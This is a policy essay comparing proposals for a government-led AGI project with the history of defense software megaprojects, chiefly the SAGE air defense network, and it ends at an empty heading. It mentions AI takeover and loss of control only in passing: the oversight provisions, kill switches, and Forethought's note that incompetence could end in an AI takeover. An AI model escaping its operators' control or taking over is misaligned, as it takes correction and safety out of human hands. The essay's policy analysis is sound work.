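# What defense software megaprojects suggest about state-led crash programs for advanced AI

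## The proposals for a state-led AGI project

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. The organizations closest to building it are the frontier labs, the private companies that make the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 a few researchers, think tanks and officials have argued that a government, or several together, should build AGI instead, or at least direct the companies that do. Some want a crash program, a government effort with top priority, large funds and a fixed early deadline, in which speed matters more than cost. Their usual model is the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that produced the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

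Governments have also run urgent computing projects, with a less famous and more mixed record. Since the 1950s, the United States has built a computerized air defense network, attempted missile defenses that depended on enormous software programs, tried twice to replace its air traffic control computers, and worked from 2010 on a new ground control system for its GPS satellites. In the 1980s, the United States and Japan both funded national AI programs. Most of these were megaprojects, meaning projects that cost roughly a billion dollars or more and involve many organizations for years. Their costs, delays and results are the nearest thing to evidence on how a state-run AGI project would go.

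### The American proposals

The idea gained official backing in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to monitor the security side of trade with China. The first of the ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve commissioners voted for the text. Congress would give the executive branch money and authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. The secretary of defense would give the project's supplies a DX rating, the highest priority for defense orders, which puts them ahead of a supplier's other work.

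The commissioners left almost everything else open. Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (Reuters) that they offered no specific investment strategy. When Axios (2025) asked commissioner Michael Kuiken how the project would work, he said that it "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the Commission had more or less left the matter to the executive branch. He added that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program had both worked through contracts with industry.

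In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had fired earlier that year, predicted a state-led AGI project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He called his main claim descriptive. He argued that officials will not leave superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) to start-ups once they believe it is close. He did not expect outright nationalization. The government might work with the labs as the Defense Department works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, through a joint venture with the labs and the cloud companies. The labs would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He expected the project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028 and to reach superintelligence by 2030.

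Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year asking more than a hundred specialists how a state-led AGI project could be run and how it could fail. Their report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), names the Department of Energy as the most likely owner because of its experience with supercomputers, large infrastructure, security and nuclear nonproliferation. But most of the energy, defense and security specialists they interviewed, some of them government employees, doubted that a government could run frontier AI work day to day. The report therefore leaves the building to the labs and limits the department to high-level supervision and close monitoring of security, control (whether the AI does what its operators intend) and the chain of command.

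Under Harris and Harris's plan, private investors would fund the models and take profits from any that the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, control and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund. They want the public money to come as "no-year" funds, which an agency can carry past the end of a fiscal year, so that a budget standoff in Congress could not freeze the work.

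Matt Chessen, a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell, the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, also want a large national program, but on a different model. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell 2025), published by the legal and security site Lawfare, recommends Apollo as the model, a public, civilian program that was useful well beyond its original aim. Their program would spread AI through schools and small businesses, fund safety and security research and technical approaches that companies neglect, build national data sets, expand energy production and conduct diplomacy with China to avoid a dangerous escalation. It has no single deliverable like Apollo's moon landing, so it amounts more to a policy for an economy with AGI than a project to build AGI.

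### The international proposals

Three other plans would have several governments act together, and they differ most in how much they would forbid everyone else to do.

The earliest proposal is also the most restrictive. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a treaty body that would hold the world's only license to develop advanced AI. Member states would order cloud companies to refuse any training run above a fixed amount of computation, with a suggested limit of 10²⁴ FLOP (floating point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs). The consortium's researchers would begin with models at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and rework them into designs that people can interpret and bound. They would move to more capable systems only after proving the current ones safe, and would otherwise stop and wait.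 MAGIC would therefore be a megaproject but, by design, not a crash program. The researchers would pass strict background checks and work on systems cut off from the internet. A second version, in *Taking control* (2023), keeps these precautions and makes the consortium itself responsible for preventing illegal development elsewhere, which the first version leaves to the member states. It also promises the world "democratic oversight", which is hard to reconcile with closed facilities and strict limits on access.

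"CERN for AI" is named after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), an institutional blueprint from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, is the fullest version of the proposal. The blueprint describes an institution whose member countries keep final control. The members would at first be the states of the EU and the European Economic Area, with trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Two independent expert boards would advise on its mission and on when to scale up and deploy models. Legally, it would be a Joint Undertaking, a type of public body that the EU treaties already provide for. An earlier report, the International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, set the budget at €30–35 billion over three years, mainly to secure competitive computing power.

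The CERN name makes the plan sound somewhat better than it is. As Chatham House points out, CERN has historically done fundamental science, and its accelerators let countries pool money and expertise for research they could not do alone. A body that trained general-purpose AI would make something its members could sell or use against one another.

Because of that commercial and strategic side, Forethought, a research group, prefers a different precedent, which it describes in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to own a global satellite communications system. The United States held 60.1 percent of the votes but needed some allied votes for important decisions. COMSAT, a private company that the US government had created for the purpose, managed the system and hired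 other companies by competitive contract to build the satellites. The first satellite was launched in 1965, and the system reached every continent by 1969. The original arrangement was temporary, and new agreements in 1973 capped the American share of the votes at 40 percent.

Intelsat was a multinational technology project that delivered on time, but it began with a technology that the United States had already shown to work. An American communications satellite had flown in 1958, and COMSAT had contracted for Intelsat's first satellite before the founding agreements existed.

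Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a draft treaty based on the precedent. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to a kill switch. Members would need permission for any other training run above 10²⁷ FLOP. That threshold is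 a thousand times the MAGIC limit of 2023, which suggests that such limits become outdated quickly. The note describes itself as work in progress and its specifics as almost certainly wrong.

| Proposal | Owner | Builder | Payer | Overseer | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2024 | Left open | AI, cloud and data center companies on multiyear contracts | Congress | Left open | None; a race with China |
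| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Joint venture of government, labs and cloud companies | Merged labs at a secure site | Congress, with trillions | Government chain of command; Congress | Forecast: start by 2028, superintelligence by 2030 |
| Harris and Harris, 2025 | Department of Energy | Frontier labs, in partnership | Investors for models; government for security, control and oversight | Oversight team with direct access to researchers | None; a secure data center to start within months |
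| Chessen and Martell, 2025 | Civilian federal program, no agency named | Companies, universities, states | Federal baseline funding | Public scrutiny | None |
| CERN for AI, Petropoulos and colleagues, 2025 | Member countries | A new research institution | €30–35 billion over three years (earlier report) | Member countries, with two expert boards | None |
| MAGIC, Hausenloy and colleagues, 2023 | Member states, by treaty | The consortium itself | Member states | Member states | None; work stops if safety is unproven |
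| Intelsat for AGI, Forethought, 2026 | Members, by equity | One or more contracted companies | Members and private investors | Board of governors with weighted votes | None; new terms five years after AGI, or in 2045 if sooner |

The only date in the table for a finished system is Aschenbrenner's 2030, which he offered as a forecast. The Commission's program has the priority and funding of a crash program, but its deadline depends on China's progress. Without a set date, nobody can judge whether such a project is late.

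A state-led AGI project would also cost far more than the historical programs it is named after. Chessen and Martell put the Manhattan Project and Apollo each at about 0.4 percent of American GDP a year, or $100 billion today. Harris and Harris expect a national project to cost significantly more each year than the $300 billion that analysts expected the largest cloud companies to spend on infrastructure in 2025, mostly for AI. On those figures, an AGI project would take over three times the share of GDP that the earlier programs did. The Harris and Harris plan and Forethought's both include private investors because Congress would probably not fund the whole project.

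### What exists at the end of 2026

None of these projects exists. Two federal initiatives have names grand enough to invite confusion with them.

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to apply AI to science. By July 2026 it involved more than 15 agencies, and the Department of Energy had newly selected 278 projects, according to The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Researchers can use federal data, computing power and AI tools through a shared platform to work on problems ranging from childhood cancer and the power grid to the design of weapon components. Some researchers will train specialized models. AGI is not on the list of challenges, and the $5 billion announced is about a sixtieth of what the cloud companies expected to spend in 2025 alone.

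The Super Intelligence Force is a committee of officials with other jobs, and the announcement does not assign it a model to build. Trump announced it on October 4, 2026, five days after he signed an order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" in federal usage with "super intelligence", as The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records, so the name does not imply AI smarter than people. According to Trump's statement in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), its task is "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" so that America keeps its lead. The American Bazaar's *Trump creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026) lists the leaders: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the head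 of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

A few days before, executives of the leading AI companies had signed a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. It has four layers of safety controls. Trump called it "self-policing and morally binding", The American Bazaar reported. This is the closest event so far to Aschenbrenner's forecast that the companies would volunteer to merge under the state, though they agreed only to rules and remain competitors. His window for the start of a government project has only just opened.

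The European Commission has announced RAISE, a Resource for AI Science in Europe, which the Centre for Future Generations thought could become the research hub of a CERN for AI if the Commission designed it properly. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* calls for a single pan-European research center and criticizes the Commission's steps as far short of what Europe needs. Any European project would also start far behind. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* puts the EU's share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 5 percent, compared with 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China.

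### The reasons and the replies

Rivalry with China is the most influential argument in Washington for a state-led project. Kuiken told Axios that it was "critical for the United States to be the first mover". Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he acknowledged the risks but said he would still rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government. He also wanted the country to assume that Chinese progress would surprise it, since intelligence agencies might not warn it in time.

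Chessen and Martell accept that the United States and China are rivals but doubt that a state-led AGI project is the right response. They argue that a contest to build data centers and power plants favors China, which planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and adds generating capacity five times as fast as the United States. They also reject the idea that AGI is a "wonder weapon" that would bring victory just by existing. If it is a general-purpose technology like electricity, the advantage goes to the country that uses it most widely, and a secret project is a poor way to spread its use. A militarized American program could also provoke the race it was meant to win. Harris and Harris, who favor moving quickly, concede much of this last point. The project's energy use would be impossible to hide, so China would know about it from the start, and they expect China to speed up its own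 work and try to sabotage the American project. But they argue that private labs close to superintelligence would draw the same response.

Harris and Harris present the best case that China may already run such a project. In January 2025 China announced an investment of one trillion yuan in AI infrastructure, about $137 billion at the exchange rate and $275 billion after adjusting for Chinese prices. Press reports said that the company DeepSeek was collecting some employees' passports, that local governments were warning off headhunters, and that provincial party officials were screening its would-be investors. This is evidence that the state funds and guards its companies, but not that it runs one program with one owner, one budget and a schedule. Harris and Harris say only that the investment could be read as a first move toward a coordinated strategy. It is not publicly established whether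 Beijing has since combined its efforts into a single project. The argument from China therefore rests on what China could do, which may be enough for a commissioner who plans for surprise but does not show how short the deadline should be.

The second reason is theft. Anyone who copies a trained model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model. Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably cannot withstand the full effort of Chinese intelligence, and that security alone would make a government project necessary. Harris and Harris believe Chinese agents have almost certainly penetrated all the leading American labs. They also report that several teams are studying whether engineers could harden an existing data center to the required standard, and that the preliminary answer is no, so a project would need new buildings.

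Yet Harris and Harris also want the government to secure the labs even if it never starts a project. If it can do that, the risk of theft is a reason for guards, vetting and more secure buildings, but not for government ownership. Security is harder for the international plans. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that inclusive membership conflicts with security, and Forethought lists the larger number of parties among the drawbacks of its own scheme.

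The third reason is public control. Aschenbrenner argues that it would be absurd to let a chief executive command what will at first be the most powerful weapon in the world, when constitutions, courts and civilian command of the military have centuries of practice behind them. His argument relies a good deal on the comparison with nuclear weapons. Rebecca Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* how common this comparison has become. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons finds the analogy useful on one point, the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person. In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear launch. Polls find most Americans uneasy with that arrangement, and members of Congress have proposed laws against it. An AGI project with a nuclear-style chain of command would replace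 a handful of powerful executives with one powerful official.

Gibbons also notes that the nuclear analogy is limited, because a launched missile does its harm directly, while a released model does harm later, through the people who use it. Nothing in the nuclear world resembles publishing a powerful tool for general use, and a launch procedure would do little to prevent this later harm. She concludes that the government needs space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, but a crash program gives those up first.

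The proponents have some answers on control. Harris and Harris would require several people to approve major decisions, protect whistleblowers, and let overseers talk directly to researchers rather than through managers. Forethought would divide power among countries because it expects allies to insist on checks that a single government might drop. Chessen and Martell would avoid the problem by keeping the program open. Each of these measures would sacrifice some speed or secrecy, and a government that started the project because of China would be under pressure to skimp on them.

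Safety, the last of the four reasons, depends on having a lead. Competing companies have a motive to hurry, whereas a single project far ahead of its rivals could pause. Aschenbrenner talks about using some of the lead for safety, and Forethought wants very large training runs for the same purpose, even though they would bring AGI sooner. But a lead can only be used once. Aschenbrenner imagines a moment when safety tests are ambiguous and a three-month delay would help, but intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He does not say what the project's leaders should do. The MAGIC proposal avoids this dilemma by banning competing projects, but explicitly leaves aside whether states would ever agree to such a ban. None of the security professionals Harris and Harris interviewed took cooperation with China or Russia on the matter seriously.

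All four reasons assume that the government can run the project competently, and the proponents are frank about their doubts. Aschenbrenner expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted", and recalls that the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months in 1940 for $6,000 to support his atomic research. The project's competence is, he writes, perhaps the most important open variable, and almost nobody has studied it. The specialists interviewed by Harris and Harris doubted that the government could manage the work, and Forethought lists bureaucratic incompetence among the ways an international project could end in an AI takeover. Even if the proponents are right about China, theft and corporate power, their case could still fail if the government cannot run the project well.

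### Why software is the closer comparison

Advocates of a state-led AGI project cite the Manhattan Project and Apollo to show that a government can manage one. People remember both because they succeeded, so they are weak evidence of how such projects usually turn out. The Manhattan Project also differed in kind from an AGI project because it had, as Chessen and Martell put it, a single use case. Its engineers faced severe technical problems, but everyone knew what a working bomb would do, and one test in the desert was enough to show whether they had built one.

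Large software projects rarely have that advantage. They begin with requirements, the written statement of what a system must do, which often change during the work because users discover what they need, the threat changes, or the computers become obsolete. Parts built separately can pass their own tests and then fail when combined. Testers can try only a small share of the situations the system will meet in use. Progress is also harder to see than in building a factory, and a program that its managers report as 90 percent complete may be nowhere near done.

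An AGI project would share most of these traits. Its product would be general-purpose software that is constantly revised and has to behave well in situations nobody listed in advance, and the people in charge would depend on contractors to tell them how it was going. There is also no settled definition of the goal. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain, but adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only equaled people would meet the first part of this definition and fail the second. Forethought also requires that the AI do the work more cheaply than people do, and would have an expert committee decide, if necessary, when AGI has been achieved, which was not needed for a bomb.

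The comparison with defense software has at least two obvious limits. Engineers train a modern AI model on data and then find out what it can do, rather than writing it line by line to a specification. And much of the money would go into data centers, chips and power supply, which have more in common with the Manhattan Project's uranium plants than with code. Still, proponents disagree about or don't address who sets the requirements, who makes the parts work together, and who can stop a release. Those same questions determined whether the big software programs succeeded.

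### The yardsticks

Auditors measure a program against its baseline, which is its approved cost, schedule and list of functions. In the United States the chief auditor is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress and was called the General Accounting Office until 2004. If Congress approves a system with ten functions for $1 billion, due in five years, and it arrives after eight years at $1.5 billion with seven working functions, it has missed all three parts of its baseline.

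Cost growth is the rise from the baseline estimate to the current or final cost, here 50 percent. The year of each figure matters, because inflation alone can make an old program look badly managed or make an unchanged estimate look like an increase when it is restated in later dollars. Schedule slip is the time between the promised date and the actual or newly forecast one, here three years. Capability shortfall covers functions that managers cut or weakened and those that events made useless before delivery. The example has three such functions, and would have more if the threat that justified the system had disappeared in the meantime. The three measures have to be read together, since a program office, the government team that runs a project, can stay within budget by dropping functions or meet its date by delivering something that does not work. It can also ask for a new baseline halfway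 through. The overrun then no longer appears in the official figures, so a fair comparison uses the original baseline.

Concurrency means starting production or deployment before development and testing are finished. It can save years, but if testing turns up a serious fault, the builders must repair or scrap everything they have already made. Harris and Harris recommend a form of concurrency when they advise breaking ground on a secure data center before anyone has approved a project or knows which chips the building will hold.

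The Commission wants multiyear contracts with the AI companies but did not say whether they should be cost-plus or fixed-price. Under a cost-plus contract, the government repays the contractor's costs and adds a fee, so it bears most of any overrun. Agencies use these contracts when nobody can estimate the cost of the work in advance, and it is hard to name a better example than AGI. A fixed price would shift the risk to the companies, which would then refuse the job or charge heavily for it.

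## SAGE, the computerized air defense network

SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was a network of computer centers that the US Air Force built to find Soviet bombers on radar and direct fighters and missiles against them. Its computers had to work in real time, keeping up with aircraft in flight, whereas most earlier digital computers did scientific calculations that were less urgent. The first center began operating in the summer of 1958, and the whole network in 1963.

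The project had the priority and the money of a crash program. In September 1949 an American weather plane collected air samples east of the Soviet Union's Kamchatka Peninsula. The samples contained radioactive debris that only an atomic explosion could explain, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's history of the project. The Korean War began the next summer. *The Birth of SAGE*, the Air Force's official history, reports that the government had authorized 75 radar stations by the end of 1950. In February 1952 the secretary of the Air Force gave air defense top priority and promised MIT whatever funding it required, according to *The SAGE Air Defense System* (Jacobs 1986), a memoir by an engineer who came to manage much of the programming.

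MIT already had a suitable computer, Whirlwind, which had begun in 1944 as the controller for a Navy flight simulator. It cost about $5 million, when most computer projects cost between $100,000 and $500,000. The Navy was ready to cut its budget by about 90 percent when the Soviet bomb gave the machine a new purpose. In April 1951 MIT's engineers used it to guide a live interception. The historian Paul Edwards told Whirlwind's story in *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998), a public talk he gave with the SAGE veterans Earnest and Wong.

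### From radar report to interceptor

The Air Force divided the country into sectors, each with a direction center in a four-story concrete blockhouse. According to the Computer History Museum's *How Big Was SAGE?*, specialized computers at the radar sites processed the signals and sent the data to the direction center over dedicated telephone lines. The center's main computer, an IBM AN/FSQ-7, checked each report against the data in its memory and showed each aircraft's path, called its track, on the operators' screens.

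Surveillance operators passed unidentified tracks to an identification section, which decided whether they were hostile. If they were, an officer called a weapons director assigned the interception to an intercept director. The computer calculated the direction, speed and altitude that would bring a fighter to the target. At first controllers gave these instructions to the pilot by voice radio, and later a data link sent them to a cockpit display. After the attack the computer guided the fighter home. The computer could not launch a weapon by itself, because one officer had to designate the target and another had to order the launch.

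The program repeated its basic cycle about every 17 seconds, the time a long-range radar took to turn once. Each center had two computers, so one could take over if the other failed. Combat centers, one level up, followed the battle across several sectors.

### The builders

Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT set up for air defense in 1951, designed SAGE and wrote the first version of the main program. IBM made the central computers and Burroughs the ones at the radar sites. Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of the telephone company AT&T, helped the Air Force manage the purchase and ran acceptance tests at the sites with its sister company, Bell Laboratories. RAND, a California research organization that worked for the Air Force, supplied programmers and agreed to take over the program after the first three sites. This work soon outgrew the rest of RAND, which spun it off in December 1956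 as the System Development Corporation (SDC).

Lincoln acted as systems integrator, responsible for making the separate parts work together, but it had no legal authority over the other organizations. Jacobs responded with a small office that looked for problems, proposed solutions and called everyone together to agree on them. Robert Everett, who ran the division with him, wrote in the foreword to the memoir that these "thousand-man meetings" worked because everyone wanted the problems solved and nobody else wanted responsibility for the whole system. But when the Air Force asked Lincoln in September 1956 to manage the fitting of weapons to SAGE, Lincoln declined. No organization took permanent responsibility for the job until July 1958, when the first center opened and the engineers of Everett's division became the core of a new company, MITRE.

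Some of the worst faults appeared where two contractors' work met. Les Earnest, who worked on weapons integration, recalled that one company built the transmitter for the cockpit data link and another built the receiver. The companies had agreed how many bits each data item would take but not which bit came first, so one of them had to redesign its equipment.

Another fault involved Bomarc, an antiaircraft missile that SAGE controlled. Crews could test a missile's electronics by sending it practice firing commands. Earnest's group found that if a crew then switched from "test" to "operate" without resetting each missile, all of them would rise and fire. Boeing quickly fixed this. While certifying Bomarc to carry nuclear warheads, the group also found that if both telephone lines to a launch site failed, the site's equipment could turn line noise into random commands. A launch was extremely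 unlikely, but a missile might rise into firing position and then abort. This happened in the suburbs of Washington two weeks after Earnest published the analysis.

### Writing the program

Herbert Benington was one of the two engineers in charge of programming at Lincoln. In June 1956 he explained how his group worked to a symposium of programmers, many of whom hoped to write software for less than a dollar an instruction (one elementary step, such as adding two numbers). He told them that Lincoln could not write software for less than about $50 an instruction. His paper, *Production of Large Computer Programs*, did not name SAGE, which the Air Force had not yet announced. He republished it in 1983 with a foreword about what had gone wrong.

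Lincoln started from a working prototype. Its experimental network on Cape Cod, which ran on Whirlwind, went into full operation in September 1953. The prototype program had 35,000 instructions and performed all the basic functions of air defense, and twenty people understood it in detail. For the production system the group wrote a new program of more than 100,000 instructions, on a much more powerful computer, in nine phases:

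| Phase | Work | Man-years | Computer hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational plan | Engineers and users set the broad requirements | Not estimated | 0 |
| Operational specifications | Define exactly what the system must do with its inputs | 30 | 0 |
| Program specifications | Divide the program into parts and allot time and storage | 10 | 0 |
| Coding specifications | Define the output of each part | 30 | 0 |
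| Coding | Write the instructions | 10 | 0 |
| Parameter testing | Run each part alone in simulated surroundings | 20 | 1,000 |
| Assembly testing | Join the parts and test with simulated, then live, data | 30 | 2,000 |
| Shakedown | Run the program in its real environment | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| Evaluation | Judge the working system | Not estimated | Not estimated |

Coding takes only 10 of the 130 man-years. Specifications take 70 and testing 50, even without the last two phases. Benington's cost estimate follows from these totals:

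- Labor: 130 man-years at $15,000 each comes to $1.95 million.
- Overhead of 100 percent, for management and supporting programs, adds another $1.95 million.
- Computer time: 3,000 hours at $500 each comes to $1.5 million.

The total is $5.4 million, or $54 per instruction for a 100,000-instruction program. Benington gave these figures as $5.5 million and $55. His wording is ambiguous because he also describes the $15,000 as including overhead, but his total requires doubling that figure. The estimate leaves out programmer training, as well as shakedown and evaluation, for which he put question marks, so it is closer to a minimum than to a record of what the Air Force paid.

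Training was a large omission. Lincoln expected to need more than 200 new programmers. James Wong, who joined the project from RAND, recalled that the whole country had about that many experienced ones, 25 of them at RAND. IBM set up a two-month course that eventually trained more than 500 people. The recruiters had wanted engineers, but the shortage forced them to take mathematicians, musicians and psychologists. To Jacobs's surprise, these recruits became good programmers at nearly the same rate as engineers. By his account, an "experienced" programmer was someone who had once finished a program, and many of them immediately became supervisors.

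Because the recruits were so inexperienced, Benington's group first wrote a set of tools, about 40,000 instructions long, to help them write and test their parts. Colleagues argued over whether to spend effort on tools while the air defense program waited. Supporting software kept growing, and Benington later put the project's total at close to half a million instructions, only about a quarter of which served air defense itself.

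### The slip of 1956

By 1956 the programmers knew they would miss their deadline. They had set the targets for tracking and interception too high, and training and programming were taking longer than planned. Jacobs and Wes Melahn, RAND's senior technical man at Lincoln, concluded that the first operational program needed about another year. The schedule for all of SAGE depended on that program, so Jacobs had to report the delay to the Air Force's project office in New York.

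Jacobs remembered "both alarm and relief" at the delay. The relief came because other groups had fallen behind without reporting it, and the larger delay would now hide theirs. The radar-site computer, for instance, was also late and existed only as a laboratory model, which Burroughs turned into a production machine in 18 months of crash work. Jacobs wrote thirty years later and admits that retelling has altered some of his memories, but he had no obvious reason to invent relief at a delay he had to report himself. If he is right, the official schedule was already wrong in several places, and each group benefited from waiting for another to admit a delay first.

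General Earle Partridge of the Air Defense Command, the commander who would use the system, got an accurate picture, partly from a private conversation with George Valley, the MIT professor who had started the project. Valley's earlier account matched the formal briefing.

The program, already late, then turned out to be too slow. Once the specifications showed how long each procedure would take, the programmers calculated that the computer could not handle the planned number of tracks within its 17-second cycle. Jacobs describes a "rather drastic cut" in some functions. The programmers dropped others entirely and rewrote parts of the program. Jacobs does not list the lost functions or give the planned and final numbers of tracks, so it is unclear how much capability was lost.

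The people involved explained the delay in different ways. Benington called the jump from 35,000 instructions to more than 100,000 the "biggest mistake". He wrote in 1983 that if he could do it again, he would build a framework that could hold 250,000 instructions, move the existing 35,000 into it almost unchanged, and then test and extend the result. He estimated that this would have halved the cost of developing the software. In the editor's note to the reprint, another veteran of the project attributes the delay to the time spent on tools, and says the tools were worth it. Jacobs stresses overambition and training.

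These explanations are compatible, since a smaller first version would have needed fewer new people and less preparation. Benington's 50 percent is a guess made in hindsight, and no comparable project tested it. The Air Force got a reduced system after the programmers had spent time on functions they later cut. This weakens the most likely objection to a modest first version, that it would have given the Air Force a weaker system.

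The schedule also made it harder to learn from the prototype. Some of Lincoln's managers thought the group producing SAGE was deliberately ignoring the results from Cape Cod. At a tense meeting, Everett replied that the design was essentially set but that he would change anything for which the critics could make a substantial case. The critics did not have the staff to make such a case, so Jacobs's side, as he admits, won "by default".

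The design was fixed so early partly because production overlapped with development. IBM received its first production contract for the computers in February 1954, but the operational plan that defined the complete system did not appear until March 1955. At the first center, on McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey, installers had to test new hardware, software and procedures all at once. Wong took part in what he called "massive manning", with 70 programmers working at the site day and night. Hardware and software teams blamed each other for faults.

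Later work went much better. The second center needed 40 programmers and later ones only 15. A team that included many RAND and SDC programmers finished the simpler program for the combat centers ahead of schedule and under its estimate. According to Benington, later modifications at dozens of sites slipped by a few weeks at most. He credited engineering discipline, including careful records, independent testing and one chief engineer responsible for the whole.

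### What it cost

Published cost totals for SAGE range from about $2 billion to $12 billion, largely because they seem to cover different things. The narrowest comes from McMullen's *Command and Control Planning*, an official Air Force history. It reports a November 1958 plan that forecast $2.195 billion through fiscal year 1964 for the system itself, which was still under construction.

IBM gives a common estimate of about $8 billion for SAGE, which it says includes 56 computers at $30 million each. The computers would total $1.68 billion, leaving more than $6 billion for everything else. Edwards gives $4 billion to $12 billion in roughly 1960 dollars and calls the total hard to calculate. The Computer History Museum puts it at over $10 billion, or more than $70 billion in 2000 dollars. None of the three itemizes the rest. MITRE's *The SAGE Story* ranks the project above the Manhattan Project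 in both cost and personnel. It describes a system with hundreds of radars, whereas Jacobs says the radars were technically not part of SAGE. The larger totals probably include radars and perhaps weapons, communications and years of operation.

Even the price of the computers is uncertain. Edwards says IBM received about $500 million for all 56, less than a third of the total implied by IBM's own price of $30 million each. Perhaps the $30 million includes installation and support.

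Cost growth is therefore impossible to calculate with any confidence. According to Noble's *SAGE System*, the scientists of Project Charles, the 1951 study that recommended the system, envisioned a $2 billion continental defense. The museum's figure suggests a fivefold increase over that, and the Air Force's forecast suggests almost none. Neither comparison is fair, because the $2 billion also covered a chain of early warning radars in the far north.

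Software was a small part of any of these totals. Even ten times Benington's estimate would be about 2.5 percent of the Air Force's narrow figure, yet the software delayed the first center. A government that decided what to monitor by spending alone would have focused on the buildings and computers.

### Whether it worked

SAGE's computers were extremely reliable for their time. Edwards puts their downtime at one to ten hours a year, while other machines were out of service for weeks. It is much harder to say whether SAGE could have stopped a bomber raid.

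One reason is that nobody had specified what stopping a raid meant. Earnest said that SAGE had no performance requirement for meeting a bomber threat. Jacobs, who was far more loyal to SAGE, concedes that Lincoln could find no acceptable way to measure the system's value in contrived scenarios. Testers instead compared each center with the experimental sector at Lincoln, so a center could pass by matching the prototype even if the prototype would have failed in a war. The British won the Battle of Britain while shooting down about a tenth of the attacking planes, but SAGE would have had to do far better, because half a dozen nuclear bombers getting through would have been a catastrophe.

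Earnest thought that jamming would have defeated SAGE in an instant. In his first week at Lincoln he asked a radar specialist what the system did if the enemy jammed it, and the specialist answered, "we shut down". Earnest added that engineers later tried to cope with jamming, but he did not rate their attempts highly. Edwards said that many of the system's tests had been fudged. Other veterans are less dismissive. *Return to SAGE*, by a former SAGE officer, describes a contest of jamming and counter-jamming in which at least one type of radar had serious defenses. American bombers jammed at full strength in an annual exercise of the late 1960s, but a former controller explains in *Stories about SAGE* that the exercise's main purpose was to test the Army's antiaircraft missiles.

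The largest exercises were the Sky Shield simulations of the early 1960s. In October 1961, the authorities grounded civilian aircraft for 12 hours while American B-47 and B-52 bombers simulated a Soviet attack, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *This Is Only a Test*. Johnson's *Operation Sky Shield* (2025) finds that the exercises exposed the bombers' weaknesses. The US Strategic Air Command replaced high-altitude formations with single aircraft flying low, added jamming equipment and canceled plans for new high-altitude bombers. These changes suggest that the defenses posed some threat, but they also made the bombers harder to stop, and Soviet planners could have made the same changes.

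Missiles were a more basic problem. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, about nine months before the McGuire center opened. A rocket that could reach orbit could soon carry a warhead to America, and SAGE could neither detect such a missile nor direct anything against it. Its large concrete blockhouses were also easy targets, and McMullen notes that a handful of missiles could have crippled the defense against bombers too. Earnest says MIT wanted the computers underground, but the Pentagon refused because of the expense. The Air Force put many of the centers on bomber bases, which the Soviet Union would have attacked first.

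The Air Force spent two years trying to fix this weakness. A 1958 plan called for nine underground centers in the United States and one in Canada, with new transistorized computers, and would have added $272 million to the cost. The Air Force approved it in February 1959 and canceled it in March 1960. In 1961, before deployment was complete, the new secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, asked what would happen if he shut SAGE down entirely. His research staff advised keeping it, but only as a "pre-battle" system, with a separate backup that might survive an attack.

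SAGE was thus obsolete against the main threat before it was finished. It still had some use, since the Soviet Union kept its bombers. Its critics thought it would fail in its first battle, but the Air Force ran the last of the original vacuum-tube computers until 1983.

### What it left behind

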